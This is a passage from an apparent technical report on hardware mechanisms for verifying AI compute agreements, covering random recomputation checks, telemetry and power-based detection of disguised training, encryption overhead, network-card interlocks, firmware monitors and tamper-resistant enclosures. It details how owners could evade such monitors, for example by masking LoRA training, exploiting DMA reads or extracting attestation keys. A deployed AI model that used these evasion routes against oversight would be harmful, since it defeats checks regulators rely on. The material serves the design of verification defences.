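Larger batches would lower the kernel rate by making each kernel take longer, but kernels would have to take about 77 times as long to bring the rate down to ten a second. At 1,000 kernels a second, one accelerator would produce 1 MB of log a second, or nearly 8 TB in 90 days, compared with 78 GB on the original estimate. This matters for a guarantee processor inside a network card, because Petrie and Aarne want it to store months of logs.

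The log may compress well, because training repeats nearly the same sequence thousands of times. The guarantee processor could store the sequence once and record only the differences. A developer could also declare a whole layer as one operation, although the guarantee processor would then do more work whenever it checked one.

### Checking a random sample

A declaration can be false, and the guarantee processor is far too slow to check it by repeating everything the accelerator does. It can repeat a random sample of operations instead, and its chance of catching a fraud depends on how many it checks and how many are false.

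Suppose a fraction *p* of the declared operations are false. One random check misses the fraud with probability 1 − *p*. If the checks are independent, *k* of them all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of detecting it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*:

| False operations | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
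| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Petrie and Aarne propose giving the guarantee processor 1/192 of the accelerator's computing power, which would let it repeat about one operation in 192. If the accelerator performed ten operations a second, that would come to 4,500 checks a day. If one operation in 1,000 were false, the processor would have a 99% chance of finding at least one false operation within a day.

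At 770 operations a second, each operation is smaller, so the processor could check nearly 350,000 a day. If one operation in 100,000 were false, it would have a 97% chance of catching the fraud. A higher launch rate therefore makes fraud easier to detect, although it also makes the log harder to store. An owner who falsified about 880 operations on one chip would face a 99% chance of detection at either rate.

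The processor could also check part of an operation. To verify one number in the result of a matrix multiplication, it needs only one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. For two square matrices with 8,192 rows, this takes about 16,000 arithmetic steps, compared with about a trillion for the full multiplication. If the accelerator never performed the declared operation, checking almost any number in the result should reveal it. An attacker who changed only a few numbers would be more likely to escape detection.

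All these probabilities hold only if the processor reads the real data at the right moment. An accelerator that runs hundreds of kernels a second soon overwrites their inputs, so a badly timed check could raise a false alarm or miss a fraud. Results can also differ slightly without any fraud, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. The processor has to tolerate these small differences without letting an attacker hide a fraud among them.

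A compromised DMA path would cause more trouble, because every read reveals which result the processor is about to check. An altered component could calculate the correct answer for that result alone and ignore the rest. One defence would be to make the accelerator commit to a hash of its results before the processor chooses which ones to check. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar arrangement for human auditors, in which the hardware stores hashes of memory snapshots taken at random times. The developer must later produce matching snapshots, along with code and data that explain how one led to the next.

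Random checks are also poor at finding false steps that are rare but important. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of "glueing", where a developer joins the records of separate training runs and presents them as one. Every operation is genuine except at the join. If a record of a million steps contains one false step, 1,000 random checks have a 0.1% chance of finding it. A better defence is to run a test that needs little compute on every part of the record, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

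An accurate record can still mislead. For example, a developer might submit "training" code that copies finished weights out of a file disguised as data, and a verifier who reran the code would get the expected result. Possible defences include random starting weights, a random order for the training data and a check that the model remembers what it has just read, but researchers have done only limited testing of these. Showing that a set of kernels and data came only from the code the developer declared is a broader task, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also classes as unsolved.

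Finally, recomputation tests only the operations that the developer declares. An accelerator could perform all of them correctly and run undeclared work in between. To rule that out, a verifier needs a separate measure of how hard the chip was working, such as performance counter readings or power use.

### Identifying workloads from telemetry and power

In two experiments from 2026, software learned to recognise training from such measurements of GPUs, without reading any of the data. This included some cases where the researchers had disguised the training as something else.

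In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already report, including power, temperature, memory use and PCIe traffic. They took each reading once a second. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single GPU and measured the current about 10 million times a second.

| | Telemetry | Current probe |
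| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | Nine GPU models, with up to 8 GPUs in one server | One H200 |
| Recordings | 1,404 runs, including 421 of disguised training | 1,610 five-second traces, including 680 of disguised training |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2%, disguised runs included | 97%, disguised runs excluded |
| Hardest disguise, when new to the software | 42.6% detected | 48–88% detected |

Training stands out because it takes about three times as much computation as only processing the same text. After the model processes the text, a second calculation runs backwards through the model to work out how to change its weights, and this takes about twice as much computation as the first. An owner can spread the extra work out or mix it with other tasks, but cannot remove it without giving up the training.

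A single snapshot is not enough to recognise the pattern. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 ways of running models without training them, and in 101 cases the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training. Their software relies on how the readings change, usually over 30-second windows.

They then tried to defeat it over five rounds, using 20 families of disguise. Some worked very well at first. One continually adjusted the GPU's activity to imitate other work, and the original software missed it every time. After being trained on other disguises but not this one, the software caught it 80% of the time. Across all 20 families, accuracy on an unfamiliar disguise averaged 92.2%.

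In the disguise that was hardest to detect, the owner surrounded brief training updates with long periods of ordinary use. The updates were brief because they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. Rahman and Tajdari also gave the owner full knowledge of an earlier version of the software. A regulator could keep its software secret from a company more easily than from a foreign intelligence agency, and some treaties might require the software to be public.

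Gargiulo and Kulp found the same combination hardest to detect. They raised detection to at least 98% with an extra rule that looks for a short dip in power when the weights change, but they designed the rule after studying this disguise, so the figure does not measure how well the probe would handle a new one. The software caught at least 99% of the recordings that used their other three disguises, even when it had not seen the disguise before.

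Disguise also cut training speed by 28% to 69% in the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp give figures. At the upper end, an owner would need more than three times as many GPU-hours to process the same amount of text.

False alarms could be a bigger practical problem than it appears from the accuracy figures. Rahman and Tajdari's software wrongly classified about 3% of non-training work as training. In a data centre with 100,000 GPUs serving users, that rate would mean about 3,000 were wrongly flagged at any moment. A regulator could combine readings from many GPUs over several hours, or require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but a stricter threshold would also miss more hidden training.

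The experiments differ most in what the owner could fake. Telemetry reaches the monitor through software, so an owner who controls the server could invent readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari assume this cannot happen, and to ensure it they propose a protected route for the readings, signatures on each report and secure boot for the monitoring software. A firmware monitor could provide much of this. The current probe bypasses the owner's software entirely, but someone has to install it on the hardware and protect it, probably with inspectors on site.

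Cheap power meters could be a useful cross-check on telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a household smart plug and found that the GPU's own power readings closely tracked the power drawn from the wall. Several disguises also made the CPU work much harder, which added 100 watts or more at the wall but did not appear in the GPU's readings.

Both experiments were far smaller than a frontier training run. One collected telemetry from single servers, and the other used a probe on one GPU running models of at most 21 billion parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp's examples of ordinary use covered only reading a prompt, not the slower process of writing an answer. Neither study lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training jobs. A model trained this way spends long periods generating answers and then updates its weights, so a legitimate training run might look much like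 a diluted one.

Measurements like these could help to reveal training whose traffic stays inside the rack, where the NIC interlock can't see it. If the NICs recorded little traffic but the power readings showed intensive training, a verifier would know to look inside the rack. The combination is weakest for a small LoRA job on one or two GPUs, which sends nothing through the NIC and barely shows up in the power readings. That gap could be acceptable in an agreement limited to very large training runs, but enforcing a ban on adapting existing models for weapons work would require a monitor with trustworthy access to the GPU's memory.

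## Cost in speed, power and chip area

Trustworthy access to a GPU's memory would close that gap, but a monitor would add more overhead there than anywhere else. An H100 can move about 23 times as much data to and from its HBM as it can over PCIe.

An interlock or monitor can delay each message or memory access (latency) and reduce the amount of data or work the system completes per second (throughput). Throughput can stay the same when latency rises, because a circuit can start on the next packet before it finishes the last one. Either one also uses power, both to run and to be cooled, and takes up chip area that could otherwise hold memory or arithmetic units.

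A monitor tends to slow the accelerator more, use more power and take up more chip area the closer it is to the die. It has more data to handle there, which takes more circuits and energy, and there is less room for the circuits. Delays also matter more there because an accelerator reads its memory much more often than it sends a message to another rack. A few dozen extra nanoseconds make little difference to such a message, which already has to cross two network cards and at least one switch.

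### How much cost is acceptable

Petrie and Aarne don't want a flexHEG to burden developers significantly. They roughly guess that the limit is a 1–2% increase in cost in ordinary use, 5% if regulation requires the device, and 20% with high-level backing. They do not derive these figures from a survey or an economic model.

A slowdown counts towards the limit because the developer has to buy more accelerators to make up for it. A 2% loss of throughput means buying about 2% more accelerators, and a 17% loss means buying 20% more. The price of the monitor, its electricity and the staff time spent on compliance also count towards the limit.

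### Estimating the cost of encryption

Petrie and Aarne estimate that AES-256 encryption takes roughly 50 operations per byte, based on its 14 rounds of four steps each. Authentication with GCM adds about 25, for a total of 75.

An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit integer operations a second. Its NVLink connections carry up to 900 × 10^9 bytes a second, so encrypting all that traffic would take

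900 × 10^9 × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3.4%

of the chip's arithmetic capacity. The same calculation gives 11% for HBM and 0.5% for PCIe. (The printed formula for PCIe uses the HBM bandwidth by mistake, but the result is right for 128 GB/s.)

Rubin has much faster links but also does much more arithmetic. The last column below assumes that it performs five to ten times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100:

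| Path | H100 data rate | Share of H100 arithmetic | Rubin data rate | Share of Rubin arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HBM | 3 TB/s | 11% | 19.2 TB/s | 7–15% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3.4% | 3 TB/s | 1–2% |
| Network | 128 GB/s, by way of PCIe | 0.5% | 0.45 TB/s | 0.2–0.3% |

On that assumption, the ranking is the same for both chips. Encrypting network traffic takes very little arithmetic, while encrypting memory traffic could use most of the arithmetic allowed even under the 20% limit. The absolute amount of arithmetic has grown a lot. Encrypting Rubin's memory traffic would take 1.4 × 10^15 operations a second, almost three-quarters of an H100's total capacity.

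These percentages use the GPU's arithmetic as a yardstick to estimate how much silicon and energy encryption circuits might need. They are not measured slowdowns. A designer would normally give encryption its own circuits, which would run while the GPU's arithmetic units were used for training. Those circuits could need less silicon and energy than estimated, because AES mostly substitutes and rearranges bytes, which a dedicated circuit can do more efficiently than a GPU. However, the estimate leaves out buffers, key exchange and any time the accelerator spends waiting.

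It also leaves out the guarantee processor. A B200 draws up to 1,200 watts, so a guarantee processor with the proposed 1/192 of its computing power and the same efficiency would add about 6 watts. One made with an older process would probably use more.

### Preparing the key stream in advance

AES-GCM can add very little delay because it runs AES on a series of counter values instead of on the data. This produces random-looking bytes called the key stream. The sender combines each byte of data with a byte of the key stream using XOR, one of the simplest operations a circuit can perform. The receiver generates the same key stream and applies XOR again to recover the data.

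The counter values do not depend on the data, so the hardware can prepare the key stream before the data arrives. Only the XOR remains on the critical path, and Petrie and Aarne expect it to add almost no latency. The authentication code depends on the encrypted data, so the sender calculates it after encryption and sends it separately.

Circuits that prepare the key stream early still have to produce it as fast as the link carries data, and they need a buffer to store it. On an 800 Gb/s link, each microsecond of key stream prepared in advance needs 100 kB of buffer. The receiver also has to either wait for the authentication code or use data that may turn out to be false. A system that only verifies past use could use the data without waiting, because it could still record the fault.

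The sender must never use the same counter value twice with one key, since a single repeat could help an attacker work out the secret key. *RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeats by building each counter value from the connection's number and a packet count. This open-source network engine, built at ETH Zurich on an FPGA, encrypts traffic at the full 100 Gb/s of its link and adds a fixed delay of 44 nanoseconds. This is good evidence that encryption on the data path can add almost no latency and barely reduce throughput. However, BALBOA uses AES in counter mode without GCM's authentication, which an interlock would also have to perform.

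### Authenticating a random sample

If an interlock is too slow to encrypt everything, it could leave the traffic unencrypted and authenticate only some of it. Petrie and Aarne outline a procedure:

1. When two interlocks connect, one privately sends the other a key and a random seed.
2. The seed determines which blocks of data will carry a real authentication code, on average one block in *N*.
3. The sender attaches something that looks like a code to every block, but most of these are dummies.
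4. The receiver, which knows the seed, checks a random selection of the real codes.

An attacker who alters a block cannot tell whether anyone will check it. The cryptographic work falls by a factor of *N*, so with *N* = 10, the estimate for an H100's NVLink traffic would drop from 3.4% to 0.3%.

Checking only a sample of blocks means that some tampering can go undetected. If the sender authenticates one block in ten and the receiver checks half of those, each block has a 1 in 20 chance of being checked. An attacker who alters 14 blocks then has about an even chance of escaping detection, and one who alters 90 has a 1% chance. But an attacker who needs to alter only one block will escape detection 95% of the time. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest always authenticating the most important blocks, such as those that carry operation counts or descriptions of the compute graph.

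The interlock must also hide which blocks it is authenticating, so its cryptographic circuits would probably have to run continuously. Otherwise, an attacker could watch for bursts of activity. The interlock would also have to respond somewhat unpredictably to any false block it found, or an attacker could use a spare device to test which alterations go unnoticed.

Losing confidentiality may matter more than losing certainty, because anyone who taps the cable could read the weight updates, which developers want to protect. Encrypted cluster formation also controls which chips work together, and an interlock that used only random checks would lose that control. Using only random checks would suit an agreement that needs a reasonably accurate record of traffic and has another way to keep the traffic private.

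### Measured costs of confidential computing

No published measurement covers a complete interlock. The closest substitutes are measurements of confidential computing on Nvidia's GPUs, which encrypts some of the same paths. Several groups have tested it with real models.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with protection on and off, using one server of eight B200s. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company that may have an interest in low overhead figures. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) covers two models on a single H100 rented from Google's cloud. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) also uses one H100, but with different models repeatedly swapped in and out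 of its memory.

| Benchmark | GPUs | Workload | Throughput lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Answering requests, tuned software | Under 1% |
| | 4 B200s | Answering requests, 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
| | 8 B200s | Same model | About 3% |
| | 1 B200 | Answering requests, software as shipped | 35–39% |
| | 8 B200s | Training | 10–13% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% |
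| | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | 1 H100 | Several models, swapped in and out | 31–41% |

The table shows how much of its unprotected speed each system lost. The H100 figures are lower here than in the original papers, which divide the difference between the two speeds by the slower, protected speed. Wang and colleagues, for instance, give 17.7% and 21.1% for their two models.

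The losses came from communication, and the arithmetic of encryption explains little of their wide range. Asad and Grunseid found almost no effect on the GPU's own calculations. Much of the loss in answering requests came from the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU. Protection raised the time to submit one kernel from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds, because each command has to cross an encrypted channel to the GPU System Processor.

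These delays added up in a test program that imitated a model producing text for eight requests at once. Each step needed about 181 kernels. When the CPU submitted them one at a time, protection made the step 2.4 times as long. When the program recorded the whole sequence in advance as a CUDA graph and submitted it once, protection made the step only 4% longer.

Larger batches also help, because they spread a fixed delay over more work. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the penalty for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200 was high for small batches and short inputs and shrank as both grew. A benchmark that doesn't give its batch size and software settings is therefore a poor guide to how much speed another operator would lose.

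Swapping models is slow because every swap moves a full set of weights over the encrypted link from the CPU. On Asad and Grunseid's server, a single CPU core encrypted the data for each GPU at about 10 GB/s, and adding threads did not speed it up. An 800 Gb/s interlock has to handle ten times that rate in each direction, so it would need dedicated encryption circuits.

Training is the most relevant case for an interlock. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole 10–13% loss to encrypted communication between GPUs, which in their server means NVLink. To make up for it, a developer would need 11–15% more GPUs, well above the 5% limit for a regulatory requirement. An operator could avoid this loss by enclosing a whole rack and encrypting only the traffic that leaves it, but the NICs would then have the blind spot inside the rack that the previous section described.

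Protection had smaller drawbacks too. It reserved about 700 MB of memory on each B200, blocked the NVLink switch feature that sends one message to many GPUs, and disabled the tools developers use to time their kernels. It did not raise energy use.

### Programmable network cards

A network interlock needs a card that can handle traffic at full speed and still leave room for someone else's monitoring logic. For *SCENIC*, Ramhorst, Heer and colleagues (2026) built such a card from an FPGA and published the design. The card filled a 200 Gb/s link and moved data about as fast as commercial cards, with slightly higher latency. Its core functions used about 12% of the FPGA's logic and 17% of its memory blocks, which would leave plenty of space for a prototype guarantee processor.

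Speed is the harder problem. A full-sized packet on SCENIC's network is 4,178 bytes, so at 200 Gb/s one can arrive every 167 nanoseconds. SCENIC's circuits run at 391 MHz, which gives them 65 clock cycles per packet. At 800 Gb/s, a packet could arrive every 42 nanoseconds, leaving only 16 cycles. A pipeline can work on several packets at once, but a small processor running ordinary software would quickly fall behind. According to Ramhorst and colleagues, even the programmable congestion control on Nvidia's BlueField-3 cannot process every packet at full speed.

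SCENIC includes a firewall that divides its work between fixed circuits and a processor. The circuits sit on the data path and count the traffic from each source. An Arm processor beside the path reads the totals at intervals and determines whether to limit any source. One read takes about 0.3 microseconds, during which seven full packets would pass on an 800 Gb/s link. An interlock could use the same division, with circuits that measure every transfer and a guarantee processor that reads the totals and a sample of the data.

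BALBOA shows that a card can also examine the contents of packets without slowing them down. Heer and colleagues gave the card a small neural network that inspects a copy of each packet while the rest of the card processes the original. The inspection takes 44 nanoseconds per 64-byte chunk and finishes before the normal processing does. The network only looks for malware hidden among ordinary files, which is much simpler than working out what an AI developer is training.

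The open designs are still well short of the speed that an interlock needs:

| Card | Speed | Who can change its data path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BALBOA | 100 Gb/s, with 200 possible in theory | Anyone |
| SCENIC | 200 Gb/s, with 400 planned | Anyone |
| Nvidia BlueField-3 | Two links of 200 Gb/s | Mostly Nvidia |
| Nvidia ConnectX-8 | 800 Gb/s | Mostly Nvidia |

FPGAs are the main reason for this gap. BALBOA moves 512 bits per clock cycle at 250 MHz, or 128 Gb/s. A data path four times as wide running at 400 MHz would exceed 800 Gb/s, but it would be difficult to fit and connect on an FPGA. A purpose-made chip running at 1 GHz, about the speed of commercial cards, would need a path only twice as wide as BALBOA's. This favours Petrie and Aarne's suggestion of adding a small open-source block to a commercial card, because the manufacturer has already solved the speed problem.

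Reading the GPU's memory through the card may be slower than the link should allow. On one server with Nvidia GPUs, Ramhorst and colleagues measured 20 GB/s between the CPU and SCENIC instead of the 23–25 GB/s they expected, and reads from the GPU fell further short than writes. They blame part of this on that server's setup. A guarantee processor that checks only a small sample could tolerate the shortfall, but one that takes frequent snapshots of memory might not.

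How much a slower network would delay training depends on how long the GPUs spend waiting for it. Ramhorst and colleagues cite an estimate that communication will take up 50–75% of the time in future training runs. If all communication passed through interlocks, they could slow it by only about 3–4% before training took 2% longer. BALBOA's result suggests that encryption alone could stay within that limit. But it is unclear how performance would change once thousands of interlocks were also exchanging keys and attaching operation logs to messages, which could add substantial overhead when the messages are small. Asad and Grunseid did not test traffic between servers, and they expect protection to be harder there.

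### What firmware costs

A firmware monitor adds no parts and takes up no chip area, but it uses time on processors that already run other tasks. How much time it uses depends mostly on how often it has to act.

Offline licensing would add almost no overhead while the chip runs, since the firmware only counts clock cycles and checks a signature every few days. Reading a few performance counters once a second should also add little. Checking every kernel could add more, because the GPU may have to wait for the result of each check.

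For a rough estimate, suppose a firmware check delayed each kernel by 12 microseconds, as the encrypted command channel does. At the 770 kernels a second estimated earlier for training a 14-billion-parameter model on one GPU, the delays would add up to 0.9% of the running time, or less if the GPU had other work queued. Asad and Grunseid measured a longer delay, about 31 microseconds, with eight GPUs protected together, which would raise the total to 2.4%.

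The same check would be far too slow for a model serving small batches of requests. In the test program, the unprotected GPU ran about 68,000 kernels a second, and a 12-microsecond check on each would add 0.8 seconds to every second of work. The monitor would instead have to check a recorded CUDA graph once and then let it run many times. Mixture-of-experts models may be harder to check this way.

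These are estimates for a monitor that nobody has publicly built, and they assume that the management processors have time to spare. Custom silicon does not compete for processor time, but it takes up chip area. Petrie's off-switches would use an estimated 0.5% of an H100's area.

### Redesigning for faster links

Firmware and interlocks also differ in how often they need new hardware. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that an interlock on the main data path may need an upgrade whenever the links get faster, while a device that only takes measurements can stay the same for longer. Firmware also needs changes for each new GPU, but it runs on processors that come with the chip.

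Moving to a faster link can take a lot of work. SCENIC's builders started with open-source parts that other projects had designed for 100 Gb/s, and had to redesign many of them to reach 200 Gb/s. They also wrote the connections to the server and to memory from scratch, because the faster FPGA had no ready-made ones. After a similar redesign, an interlock's designers would also have to repeat their security tests and audits.

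In Petrie and Aarne's simpler version, the guarantee processor only reads a buffer, so it would not have to speed up with the link. If it read 1 GB/s, it would cover 1% of the traffic at 800 Gb/s and 0.5% at 1,600 Gb/s. With random checks, a cheat who falsified the same fraction of the data would face the same risk of detection at either speed, but hiding a fixed amount of data would be easier on the faster link.

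The circuits that measure every transfer would still have to keep up with the link, and Rubin already needs the higher of the two speeds in Petrie and Aarne's specification. If a retrofit takes two to four years to develop, its designers will have to plan for faster links than they can buy when they start.

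## Resistance to physical and software tampering

A fast monitor is worthless if the owner can switch it off or steal the key that signs its reports. How much tamper resistance it needs depends on the owner. A company that fears a fine can put fewer people and less time into an attack than a state preparing to leave a treaty.

### Who is attacking

Petrie and Aarne expect a company cheating under domestic regulation to tell only a few employees, because others might report it. If inspectors check chips at random, the company can tamper with only the small number it could plausibly report as lost. It might prefer to exploit a firmware flaw, which it could later pass off as an accident. But larger deceptions do happen, as when dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in modifying cars to pass emissions tests.

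A state that secretly cheats on a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists with advanced tools to tamper with the monitor. It may also have helped design or manufacture the monitor, which would give it a chance to plant a back door. But it would still risk detection by foreign intelligence services and random inspections.

A state that breaks a treaty openly could use thousands of experts. Its main obstacle is the time and money it has to spend on each chip.

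Outside thieves are a separate threat, because a single compromised chip may be enough to steal a model's weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI developers, describes the most capable attacks as comparable to the work of 1,000 people over several years, with expertise years ahead of published research and a budget of up to $1 billion.

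| Attacker | Likely scale | Protection needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company hiding from its regulator | A few employees | The chip's existing defences and occasional inspections may be enough |
| State cheating in secret | Hundreds of specialists | An enclosure that reliably shows tampering, plus random inspections |
| State breaking a treaty openly | Thousands of experts | An enclosure that disables the chip before the attacker gets through |
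| Foreign state stealing weights | About 1,000 experts and $1 billion | An enclosure that erases keys and data immediately |

### Attacks that scale

Suppose a physical attack takes one laboratory a day per chip. A thief who wants the weights needs to attack only one chip, but an owner who wants to free a cluster of 100,000 GPUs from monitoring has to attack all of them. That would take 20 laboratories almost 14 years, though a state with 1,000 laboratories could do it in 100 days.

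A flaw in the monitor's software would be much worse than an attack that requires delicate work on each chip. Once the owner had found a way to exploit the flaw, the same program might work on every chip within hours, at almost no extra cost. A designer should therefore worry more about flaws that all the chips share. Each device should also have its own signing key, so that stealing one does not compromise the rest.

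How much protection an attack's slowness provides also depends on how many chips the owner needs. About 5,800 H100s running at top speed could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, and twenty laboratories could prepare that many chips in 290 days. A real training run would need more chips because it would not run at top speed throughout.

Petrie and Aarne want evasion to cost most owners more than it gains them, though they don't expect any monitor to resist every attack. The cost of evasion per chip is therefore one of the most important figures for comparing monitors, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of it for an AI accelerator.

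### The record of breaks

Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker with access to the circuit board can bypass secure boot on some chips and make them accept unsigned firmware, if the chips lack specific protection against this. The demonstration they cite used a small Raspberry Pi microcontroller, so it does not show how difficult the attack would be on a data-centre GPU.

Confidential computing has a longer public record of breaks. The first three below come from a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a security blog:

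- CacheWarp (2023) was the first software attack to defeat the integrity protection of SEV-SNP, AMD's system for isolating virtual machines.
- HyperTheft (2024) allowed attackers to extract a model's weights from a protected environment.
- In February 2025, Google found that AMD processors used an insecure method to check signatures on microcode, their lowest-level code, so an attacker could load a malicious version.
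- Battering RAM and WireTap, two physical attacks from autumn 2025, defeated the protections of server CPUs that used the older DDR4 memory.
- TEE.fail, published in October 2025, extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD servers with newer DDR5 memory, using equipment that cost under $1,000 according to The Hacker News (2025), and SC Media reports that neither company planned to issue a fix.

TEE.fail matters most for the software monitors described earlier. The researchers who developed it, from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology, also obtained attestation keys. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker with these keys could defeat Nvidia's GPU confidential computing and run AI workloads without protection. A developer could therefore give an auditor a valid signature for a computation that never took place inside the protected environment.

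The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which the owner of a data centre already has. Chipmakers commonly leave physical attacks out of the threats they promise to resist, but Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access.

The attack also cost far less than the roughly $170,000 that researchers had previously estimated for comparable equipment. An estimate of an attack's cost can therefore become badly out of date as soon as someone finds a cheaper method.

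The reported keys came from CPUs. None of these reports describes anyone extracting the private key that Nvidia burns into each GPU, so a firmware meter inside the GPU could still be sound. But Thiergart and colleagues note that a Blackwell GPU depends on the CPU's protected environment to isolate its memory and verify its code. Breaking the CPU's protection can therefore undermine the GPU's.

A verifier could limit the damage from a stolen key by keeping a register of every server's key. The verifier would then notice if one key signed records for hundreds of servers, so the owner would have to attack each server separately. The equipment is cheap enough that this might still be practical for a few hundred servers.

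Vera Rubin encrypts every bus in the rack, which may make such attacks harder. But the Intel and AMD servers also encrypted their memory, so encryption alone does not show that the newer racks are safe.

### How the three options compare

Each option gives the owner a different physical task, but all of them could have a flaw that affects every device:

| Monitor | What the owner has to defeat physically | How the maker could fix a shared flaw |
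| --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware inside an existing GPU | The GPU's own secure boot and memory protection | Firmware update |
| Network-card interlock without an enclosure | Very little, since the owner can replace the card or bypass it | Firmware update |
| Network-card interlock enclosed with its GPUs | The enclosure | Firmware update, or a new enclosure if its physical design is at fault |
| Monitor built into the die | Microscopic circuits, plus any enclosure around them | Firmware update for its code, but new chips for its circuits |

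Firmware starts with the defences the manufacturer has already put on the chip, which may be good against software attacks. Petrie and Aarne report that the security logic on Nvidia's management processors appears to be formally verified, meaning engineers have proved mathematically that it follows its specification. But such a proof would not normally cover an attacker who interferes with the chip's power supply or alters its circuits. Petrie and Aarne think the limited security of existing hardware may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to break it.

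A GPU will work just as well with an ordinary network card as with a retrofitted interlock, unless the designers have paired the interlock with the GPU. Removing the interlock from a system that enforces rules would remove the control, though in a system that only verifies past use, the verifier would at least notice that the interlock's records had stopped. The enclosure therefore has to contain both the interlock and the GPUs.

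If the monitor is on the die, an attacker has to work on the chip itself, probably with a focused ion beam machine. Petrie and Aarne would add a larger enclosure to make it harder to position the tools. Smaller circuits may not be enough to prevent these attacks. In a LessWrong discussion, jonathan h, who recruits for an enclosure company called TamperSec, argues that these machines can still modify chips as advanced as the H100. TamperSec has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the argument is still a reason not to assume that attackers can't modify the die.

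A manufacturer can correct a firmware flaw with an update, but nobody can change the circuits in chips that have already left the factory. A flaw in a custom-silicon monitor could therefore expose every chip of that generation for as long as those chips remain useful.

### Showing that someone opened the enclosure

The simplest enclosure uses seals, locks and cameras, much like those inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Data centres usually have cameras already. Petrie and Aarne think a team could have a basic version ready to retrofit in one to three years. It probably would not need a battery or a way to disable the chips.

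Imperfect seals can still deter a covert adversary. If an owner has tampered with 1% of 100,000 chips, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of choosing at least one altered chip. Even if they recognise tampering only half the time, they have a 78% chance of catching the owner. But if the owner has altered just one chip, they have only a 0.3% chance of choosing it. Seals are therefore much better at protecting a limit on total computation than at protecting a secret that one chip could reveal.

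Some Cold War seals can reportedly be defeated without obvious signs. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining several kinds of seal, since an owner would find it hard to defeat all of them on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

### Meshes and keys that depend on the enclosure

A tamper-responsive enclosure detects an attack while it is happening. One method is to embed a conductive mesh in the walls and continually measure its electrical resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts or drills through the mesh. In 2019, *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* proposed a protective mesh for a server chassis containing accelerators and a security controller.

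Another method of detecting tampering measures how radio waves travel inside the enclosure, since inserting a tool changes the pattern. Petrie and Aarne note that tests of the prototype they cite used only metal probes. They would also add sensors for light, radiation, voltage and temperature, and let several of them trigger the response independently so that an attacker could not prevent it by disabling just one. All these sensors need a battery, because otherwise an attacker could unplug the rack and open it undetected.

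A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids the battery. It derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences in an object, in this case the electrical properties of the enclosure's mesh:

1. When the system starts, it measures the mesh and generates the key.
2. It uses the key to decrypt information that the monitor needs, such as its signing key.
3. If someone has damaged the mesh, the measurements produce a different key and the information stays encrypted.

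A physical unclonable function (PUF) protects the system even while it is switched off. However, generating the key may take seconds, whereas active sensing can respond in milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues suggest relying on the PUF while the system is off and switching to active measurements once the key is in use.

A PUF is a less convincing way to stop an owner from using a stolen or altered accelerator. The designers could encrypt the firmware so that the accelerator would not start without the PUF's key. But chips of the same model use much the same firmware, so an attacker who obtained one decrypted copy, perhaps from a dishonest employee, might be able to use it on all of them.

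### Disabling the chip

Erasing the monitor's keys is enough to stop it from signing false reports. Petrie and Aarne would also have each accelerator regularly send a signal that all is well, so that someone could investigate if the signal stopped. Enforcement against an owner who doesn't mind an investigation requires the enclosure to disable the accelerator permanently:

| Method | How it would disable the chip | Can it be a retrofit? |
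| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored voltage | Capacitors discharge into critical parts of the chip | Yes, without changing the accelerator die |
| Antifuses | Thousands or millions of one-time switches change the chip's configuration | No, because the chip's designer has to build them in |
| Reactive material | A thin layer on the chip burns and destroys its components | Unclear, since the method is still experimental |

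Petrie and colleagues suggest a version with microscopic fuses, which would also have to be part of the chip. Capacitors are easier to add, but an attacker who reached them before they discharged could disconnect them.

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) reports physical tests of a more drastic approach, in which small industrial explosives were used to destroy older Nvidia GPUs. Some arrangements shattered the chip, showing that physical destruction can work, but others left it intact. The tests required permits and licensed staff, and a product would also have to meet rules on transport, storage and disposal. Data-centre operators seem unlikely to accept explosives in thousands of servers.

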